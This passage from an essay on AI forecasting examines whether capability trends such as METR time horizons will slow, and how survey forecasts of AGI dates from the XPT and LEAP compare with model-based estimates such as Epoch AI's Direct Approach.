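Another way to forecast a slowdown is to look for it in the results. Ge, Bastani and Bastani, the Wharton team whose forecast *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* criticises, did this in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026). They fitted a logistic curve, or sigmoid, to METR's time horizons for the 15 leading models up to November 2025. The curve's midpoint was 6 June 2025, so by this fit growth had already begun to level off.

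This result depends heavily on how Ge and colleagues fitted the curve. They minimised squared errors in the horizons themselves, whereas METR fits a straight line to the horizons' logarithms. Without logarithms, a 50% error for GPT-2, whose horizon was a few seconds, barely affects the fit, while a 10% error for GPT-5 affects it a lot. The curve therefore depended mostly on the last few models. By their measure, it had an error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair because the two curves minimise different errors.

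The fit also implies a ceiling, which later results can test. A logistic curve levels off at twice its midpoint value. GPT-5 came out two months after the midpoint with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so a curve that passes close to the data must level off below about four and a half hours. In December 2025 METR added Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon Cotra puts at about five hours, so the data had probably passed the ceiling before the paper came out. In METR's November 2026 update, leading models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, as Faisal reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

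Changes to METR's tasks can't explain the difference. The January revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and raising the ceiling by the same percentage would bring it to only about seven hours. The choice of difficulty scale does matter, though. Fithian found that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty for AI, so a curve that bends on one scale can be straight on another.

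Ge and colleagues' second model deserves more attention because it gives a reason for slowing. In this model, an AI model's horizon depends on its base ability multiplied by a factor for reasoning, and each follows a separate logistic curve. Base ability passed the midpoint of its curve in November 2024, just after the first reasoning model came out, and reasoning would reach its midpoint in June 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levelled off.

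At METR's original doubling time of seven months, the horizon would have been about five hours in July 2026. After the midpoint, the reasoning part could at most double, so if base ability had nearly levelled off by then, the total horizon in the model could reach only about ten hours. This forecast also looks far too low. Faisal reports that in METR's November update, the exponential trend was unbroken on tasks with checkable answers.

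The idea behind the second model may still be sound. Ge and colleagues prove that if several technologies multiply one another's effects, and each follows a logistic curve, total ability can keep growing rapidly until the last one passes its midpoint. In their simplified version, the growth rate falls each time a technology matures, and with two technologies it halves after the first midpoint. The growth rate in METR's data rose instead, so under such a model new technologies must have arrived fast enough, or contributed enough, to more than offset the slowdown in old ones.

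They presented the two curves to show that the data also allowed for a plateau, not as rigorous forecasts. They expected a plateau unless another breakthrough occurred. That condition makes the theory hard to refute, because if growth continues, its supporters can say that a breakthrough must have happened, unless they define beforehand what would count as one.

### AI that does AI research

If AI systems can do AI research, a trend could speed up as its own results feed back into it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) made the evidence for this much stronger in November 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that AI was probably responsible for most of the roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic, and saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent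 further acceleration.

Using AI to do AI research does not necessarily make progress accelerate. Suppose that each time AI's research productivity doubles, the next doubling requires 1.5 times as much work as the last. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so if the first takes 12 months, the next two take 9 months and just under 7. If each doubling instead requires three times as much work as the last, it takes 1.5 times as long, and the next two take 18 months and 27. Progress speeds up only if AI's research productivity grows faster than the amount of work each doubling requires.

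The work that AI can't yet do also limits how much it can speed up research. If AI made 80% of research work instantaneous and people still did the other 20% at their old pace, research would go five times as fast. Experiments that need scarce chips could limit the speedup in the same way.

Research judgement may be part of that remaining work. Faisal reports that in METR's November tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models' designs for new evaluations were still not usable, but Claude Opus 5.5 came "borderline above the bar" on that task. A year earlier, every model had been clearly below it. Naam is more sceptical because of data from inside the companies. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

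METR's assessment is more direct evidence about the pace of research than either of these, since it examined the whole research process at a leading company, but outsiders can't check much of it. METR says Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

The assessment changed some forecasts. Lifland and colleagues now all expect that in 2027 a company will have AI researchers it would rather keep than the best human researchers. Some of their methods do not rely on feedback. A straight-line projection of the recent improvement in AI's research judgement, which assumes no further acceleration, gives July or September 2027, depending on how it treats uncertainty in the parameters. An exponential projection of how much faster staff say AI makes them work gives mid-2028,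 though Lifland and colleagues note that self-reported gains may be too optimistic. Still, a forecaster who assumes every AI trend will slow now has to explain why the pace should fall from a rate that has recently doubled.

### Slow institutions

AI can progress quickly without changing society equally quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, but expect its effects on society to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what the technology can do. They contrast this with the view, common among the heads of AI companies, that superintelligence would overcome such bottlenecks.

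A forecaster who agrees with Kapoor and colleagues has reason to expect the automation of most jobs to take a long time. They have much less reason to lower a forecast of training compute or a benchmark score, since neither requires hospitals or courts to reorganise. Kapoor and colleagues disagree with their critics largely about whether very capable AI could get around slow institutions, for instance by helping new firms replace old ones. Their thesis would be easier to test if it included a figure and a date, such as the largest share of office work they expect AI to do by 2030.

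### A constraint, a date and a sign

A forecast that a trend will slow is well founded when it includes a cause, a rough date, and an observation that would show it to be wrong. One XPT team's forecast about efficiency gains, "Such levels usually revert to the mean", includes none of these. Villalobos and his colleagues named a shortage of high-quality text as the cause and gave a date, so when models kept improving after it, readers could see that running short of text had not been enough to stop progress. Jin and colleagues also give a date, but they expect the decline around 2035–2040, and anyone who waits for it will learn too late for the forecast to be of much use.

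*METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR's January 2026 update, comes closer to meeting the standard. It estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on compute. A small part of a budget can grow much faster than the whole, but only until it makes up much of the budget. If reinforcement learning went from 1% to 50% of a company's compute in two years, while total compute grew fivefold a year, compute for reinforcement learning would grow 1,250-fold, or about 35-fold a year. After that, it could grow only slightly faster than the total.

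The predicted slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when growth was still tenfold a year, a doubling time of 3.6 months. It could still appear before the forecast period ends at the close of 2027. Someone who believes the forecast should expect the doubling time to lengthen to around seven months by then, and should shorten their timelines if it doesn't.

A slowdown would take time to detect. If growth fell from tenfold to threefold a year on 1 January 2027, the old and new trends would differ by a factor of two after seven months and a factor of four after 14. With measurements that can be off by a factor of two in either direction, data from a single new model could not distinguish the two trends before early 2028.

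## From continuing trends to a date for AGI

A growth rate alone does not give a date for AGI. A forecaster also has to judge what counts as AGI and how much input it requires. Exponential growth bias can distort the projection of growth, but the other two judgements are not about growth, and a forecaster who projects it correctly can still get either of them badly wrong.

Suppose AGI requires R times today's effective compute, and effective compute grows by g orders of magnitude a year. The wait in years is:

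log₁₀(R) / g

The table gives the wait at two growth rates. The faster rate combines current fivefold growth in training compute with a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. The slower rate combines the XPT superforecasters' median forecasts up to 2030.

| Effective compute AGI requires, relative to today | Wait at 15-fold growth a year | Wait at 2.16-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
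| 10,000 times | 3.4 years | 12 years |
| 100 million times | 6.8 years | 24 years |
| 1 trillion times | 10.2 years | 36 years |

Disagreement about how much effective compute AGI needs matters more when growth is slow. If two estimates differ by a factor of 10,000, the forecast dates differ by 3.4 years at the faster rate and 12 years at the slower one. Someone who says AGI must be many decades away because it needs a million times more effective compute may be right about the requirement but underestimating growth, since a million-fold increase takes about five years at 15-fold a year.

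### The 2022 dates and the reasons for them

The XPT asked when a single, publicly known AI system would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to identify it as an AI, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from no more than 100 hours of play. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the superforecasters' median date was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The nine AI specialists gave 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2100. During the tournament, the superforecasters' dates moved closer together while the specialists' spread out.

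Most of the teams' reasons were about what such a system would require. Those who expected it early cited the scaling hypothesis, which holds that AGI needs no further theoretical breakthroughs. They also pointed out that researchers had been reaching milestones sooner than expected, and that DeepMind's Gato could already do many different tasks. Some deferred to people who had studied the subject for longer, such as Cotra.

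Forecasters who expected a late date thought combining all four abilities in one system would be hard. One team compared AI to driverless cars, where the first 90% of the problem takes about 10% of the work. Others mentioned wars, other catastrophes, deliberate slowdowns and the poor record of past AI predictions. One team doubted that the developers of a much better system would bother to prove that it could win at Montezuma's Revenge. That doubt reasonably supports a later date for this question without implying that powerful AI will arrive late.

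The teams that discussed exponential growth seem to have understood it. One wrote that early in an S-shaped curve it is "impossible to determine where the inflection point will be". Another admitted that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI", because more compute and data might overcome the obstacles they expected.

### How much the definition matters

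After the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023, participants answered another survey, which did not reward accuracy and used two stricter definitions.

| What has to happen | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| One system meets the four XPT criteria | 50% by 2060 | 50% by 2046 |
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 20.5% by 2050, 74.8% by 2100 | 46% by 2050, 87% by 2100 |
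| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or transforms the world as profoundly | 13% by 2070 | 20% by 2070 |
| World economic output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15% in a year | 3.8% by 2070 | 15% by 2070 |

The superforecasters thought the four criteria would probably be met by 2060 but gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. The specialists' answers changed almost as much, from even odds of meeting the criteria by 2046 to a 20% chance of AGI by 2070. More people answered the later survey, but Hadshar found that those who answered both still had medians of 2060 and 2046 for the four criteria, so the change in respondents doesn't explain the difference.

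Wording affected the answers even when the definition stayed the same. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arising by 2070, but 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years (by 2072). Among experts of all kinds, the shares were 36% and 61%.

Forecasts in other surveys also depend on how AGI is defined. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that a 2023 survey of AI academics produced a median of 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. This 69-year gap is about five times the gap between the XPT's superforecasters and specialists. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* warns that an AI model could meet Metaculus's definition of AGI, which resembles the XPT criteria, and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

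### Slow growth in the Direct Approach model

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* estimates the amount of inputs AGI requires separately from how fast those inputs are growing. It compares projected input growth with an estimate of the compute needed to train a transformative model. That estimate comes from scaling laws, which relate a model's compute to how well it predicts text. Epoch AI uses these laws to estimate how much compute an AI would need for its writing to be indistinguishable from a person's over a long document.

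Hadshar ran the model with Epoch AI's default inputs, then replaced the defaults for spending and algorithmic progress with the XPT forecasts. The last column shows answers to the later survey's question about 15% economic growth. "Experts" here includes specialists in other fields.

| Inputs | Median year | By 2050 | By 2070 | By 2100 | Asked directly, by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's defaults | 2036 | 70% | 76% | 80% | – |
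| Experts' forecasts | 2052 | 49% | 65% | 74% | 16% |
| Superforecasters' forecasts | 2065 | 38% | 53% | 66% | 3.75% |

The superforecasters' slower growth delays the median date by 29 years, so a mistake about growth could change the forecast date considerably. Even with that growth, the model gives a 53% chance by 2070, 14 times the 3.75% the superforecasters gave when asked directly. Slower growth accounts for 23 of the 72 percentage points between Epoch AI's 76% and that 3.75%. The other 49 points come from doubts about the model or from differences in what the two questions count as transformative AI. For the experts, slower growth accounts for 11 points, and the remainder is also 49.

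Replacing the superforecasters' growth rates with Epoch AI's would probably have left their direct answer far below even odds. The model gives 53% with their growth rates and 76% with Epoch AI's, but their direct answer was 3.75%. One way to explain the difference between 53% and 3.75% is that they saw a 7% chance that an AI meeting the model's requirement would lead to 15% economic growth by 2070. With the same doubts, Epoch AI's growth rates would raise their answer to 7% of 76%, or about 5%. If the faster growth instead multiplied their odds by as much as it does in the model, their answer would be about 10%.

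The difference in definitions explains some of the remaining gap. Epoch AI's model estimates when an AI will be trained that matches human performance on a transformative task, whereas the survey asked about a year of extraordinary economic growth. At 15% a year, the world economy would double in five years, and it has recently grown by around 3%. A forecaster might expect the AI to exist by 2070 but think that regulation, scarce materials or slow adoption would prevent such growth. The superforecasters' 13% for AGI is more than three times their 3.75% for the economic definition, but still far below 53%. Most of them must also have doubted that the amount of compute specified by the model would be enough to replace human labour.

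Their small probabilities were not very precise, though. The same survey separately asked for the chance of 15% growth by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 3%, lower than the figure for 2070. The AI specialists were even less consistent, giving 5% for 2100 and 15% for 2070. Since anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, at least one figure in each pair must be wrong.

Hadshar also left Epoch AI's hardware assumptions unchanged, because the XPT's hardware question wasn't comparable. Slower hardware progress would have lowered the 53% and increased the share of the gap due to growth. Cotra's biological anchors model allows a rough check, because it can also take the superforecasters' hardware forecasts as inputs. It then gives about a 35% chance that the necessary compute will be affordable by 2070, which is still nine times the superforecasters' direct answer.

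### Asking forecasters to assume fast progress

If forecasters gave late dates only because they underestimated growth, those told to assume fast growth should largely agree. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran roughly this test with eight people experienced in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. They asked how likely it was that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, meaning two years would bring as much growth in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024.

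The AI forecasters gave a median of 20%, and the superforecasters gave 8%. When told to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the groups gave 20.5% and 18%, so they nearly agreed on how such an AI would affect the pace of progress.

The superforecasters and the AI forecasters disagreed about what would follow. The survey asked about extreme events such as a COVID-level disaster, or world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for every event, while the AI forecasters' was above 18%. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates but did not close the gap. The AI forecasters generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI. The superforecasters were divided on that, and cited physical and technical barriers as well as human intervention.

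This is some evidence that the disagreement is about more than growth rates. It isn't conclusive, because someone who has trouble with compounding may also fail to see what a threefold acceleration would lead to. The groups were also very small, and their members' answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

### LEAP's eighth wave

The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The question defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system could cost at most five times as much as the human labour. A footnote in the institute's post gives a different definition, under which AI outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

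The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the superforecasters' median year was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. The experts gave a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier.

The panel also forecast the 80% time horizon on METR's software tasks, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

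| Group | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | Implied doubling time | 80% horizon reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | 8.4 months | 2037 |

The forecasts for the end of the year match METR's original seven-month doubling time almost exactly. By then METR had measured a doubling time of 4.3 months for recent models, which would have led to about 5.8 hours, close to Todd's forecast of six. The panellists seem to have expected a return to the older pace.

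The forecasts soon looked too low. On 8 May METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Within 18 days of the survey's opening, the horizon had risen by about four-fifths of the gain that superforecasters expected by the end of the year. A single model can be an outlier, so this did not show that the underlying trend had sped up, but a little more progress would be enough to pass the forecasts.

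The dates for eight-hour tasks look more like exponential growth bias. If horizons kept doubling every seven months from either group's 2026 forecast, they would reach eight hours around September 2027. If they instead kept gaining the number of hours per month that the superforecasters expected during 2026, they would reach eight hours in July 2028, in line with the superforecasters' median. The experts' date of 2030 is later than even a straight line from their own 2026 forecast, so they must have expected progress to slow or thought that the two questions measured different things. The superforecasters' match with a straight line may be a coincidence, since the medians can come from different people.

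### From eight-hour tasks to AGI

Only a small part of the forecast wait for AGI comes before the eight-hour dates, whatever produced them. The superforecasters' median dates for eight-hour software tasks and AGI are 19 years apart, and the experts' are 20 years apart. The next table shows what the 19-year gap would imply if AGI required only a longer time horizon, assuming 2,000 working hours in a year.

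| Length of task AGI must complete | Doublings from 8 hours | Time needed at 3.6 months per doubling | Doubling time that gives 2047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 4.4 | 1.3 years | 52 months |
| One year of work | 8.0 | 2.4 years | 29 months |
| A 40-year career | 13.3 | 4.0 years | 17 months |

Kinniment and colleagues' latest estimate is that AI time horizons double every 3.6 months. Even if AGI required completing a career-length task, it would arrive as late as 2047 only if horizons grew at about a fifth of that pace. Some forecasters may expect such a slowdown. Others probably think AGI requires abilities that software tasks do not measure.

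There are good reasons for the second view. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do every job, because METR's test tasks resemble work given to a new hire who knows little about the project. The tasks also have clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people and vaguer goals. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of valuable work.

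LEAP's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so the last one AI reaches determines the date. If the horizon in that occupation is a thousand times shorter than in software but doubles as often, the gap is only ten doublings, or three years at the current pace. A delay of two decades requires slower growth in that occupation, or some part of the work that AI can't learn in the same way. Reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, is harder to apply when success is hard to define or takes a long time to confirm, as Newsroom America notes.

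Tests on ordinary work support some of this caution. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two models that lead its capabilities index. Epoch AI is one small research organisation, and later models could succeed within a year or two. But anyone who derives an AGI date from a time horizon has to explain why the best models do so well on benchmarks and still fall short at an office job.

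### Comparing 2022 with 2026

The superforecasters' median moved from 2060 in the XPT to 2047 in LEAP, but the questions were different. Forecasters in the XPT could answer that its criteria would never be met, whereas LEAP's median is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. With an 80% chance of that happening, the LEAP figures imply only a 40% chance of AGI by 2047. The experts' conditional median was 2050 and their conditional 75% date was 2065, so their 50% date without the condition would be about 2057, halfway between the two. If the superforecasters' dates were similarly spread out, their 50% date would be around 2054 or 2055.

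That is still earlier than 2060, and LEAP's definition of AGI is probably harder to meet than the XPT's four criteria. The superforecasters' expectations therefore seem to have changed, unless the two panels had different members. The experts' move from 2046 to 2050 is harder to interpret, because LEAP's experts were a much larger and broader group than the XPT's nine AI specialists.

LEAP also asked whether most panellists would agree that AGI exists. This could happen some years after AGI arrives, because checking every non-physical occupation would take time and some people might never accept the result. An earlier LEAP question, which was even easier to misread, asked what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios as the best description of AI in 2030. The average expert expected 23% to choose the fastest and 28% the slowest. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported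 these shares as the chances of each scenario. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objects that a person can be certain how the panel will vote without believing that each scenario's share of the vote is its probability. The institute corrected the wording, including in its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question avoids this mistake by asking for a probability, though it is the probability that most panellists will agree AGI exists.

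### What a stable bias would do to the dates

A stable bias would make people's forecast dates for AGI move earlier at a predictable rate. Suppose someone knows how much progress AGI requires but perceives only a share β of the growth. Every year, AI makes as much progress as they expected in 1/β years, so their forecast date moves earlier by 1/β − 1 years. The date moves four years earlier each year if β is 0.2, and one year earlier if β is 0.5.

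In the 3.5 years between October 2022 and April 2026, the superforecasters' published median moved 13 years earlier, which implies a β of 0.21. That is very close to the value for Wagenaar's students, but it depends on ignoring the differences between the questions. Using an unconditional date of about 2054 or 2055 gives a β of about 0.4. The experts' date moved four years later, which no positive β can produce if AI keeps progressing.

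LEAP's repeated question about AI's impact by 2040 is a better comparison, because 264 experts and superforecasters answered it both times. Both groups' average answers rose on the question's ten-level scale, and the superforecasters' average rose about twice as much as the experts'. In mid-2025, superforecasters most often compared AI to the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, but nine months later they most often chose the technology of a century, such as electricity.

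Most individual answers changed little, however. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer. Of the rest, 15% raised their answer and 11% lowered it. If nearly everyone had the same strong bias, fewer people should have lowered their forecasts that much after nine months of rapid progress. But the scale measures social impact rather than an exponentially growing quantity, and some of the changes may be noise.

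The average rise also fits deliberate trend damping, since people who expected a slowdown should revise upwards when it doesn't come. To distinguish damping from bias, LEAP could repeat its time-horizon question every few months and compare the doubling times that each person's answers imply. Someone who has learned from fast progress should forecast a shorter doubling time than before, while someone with a stable bias would start from the new, longer horizon but still underestimate its growth.
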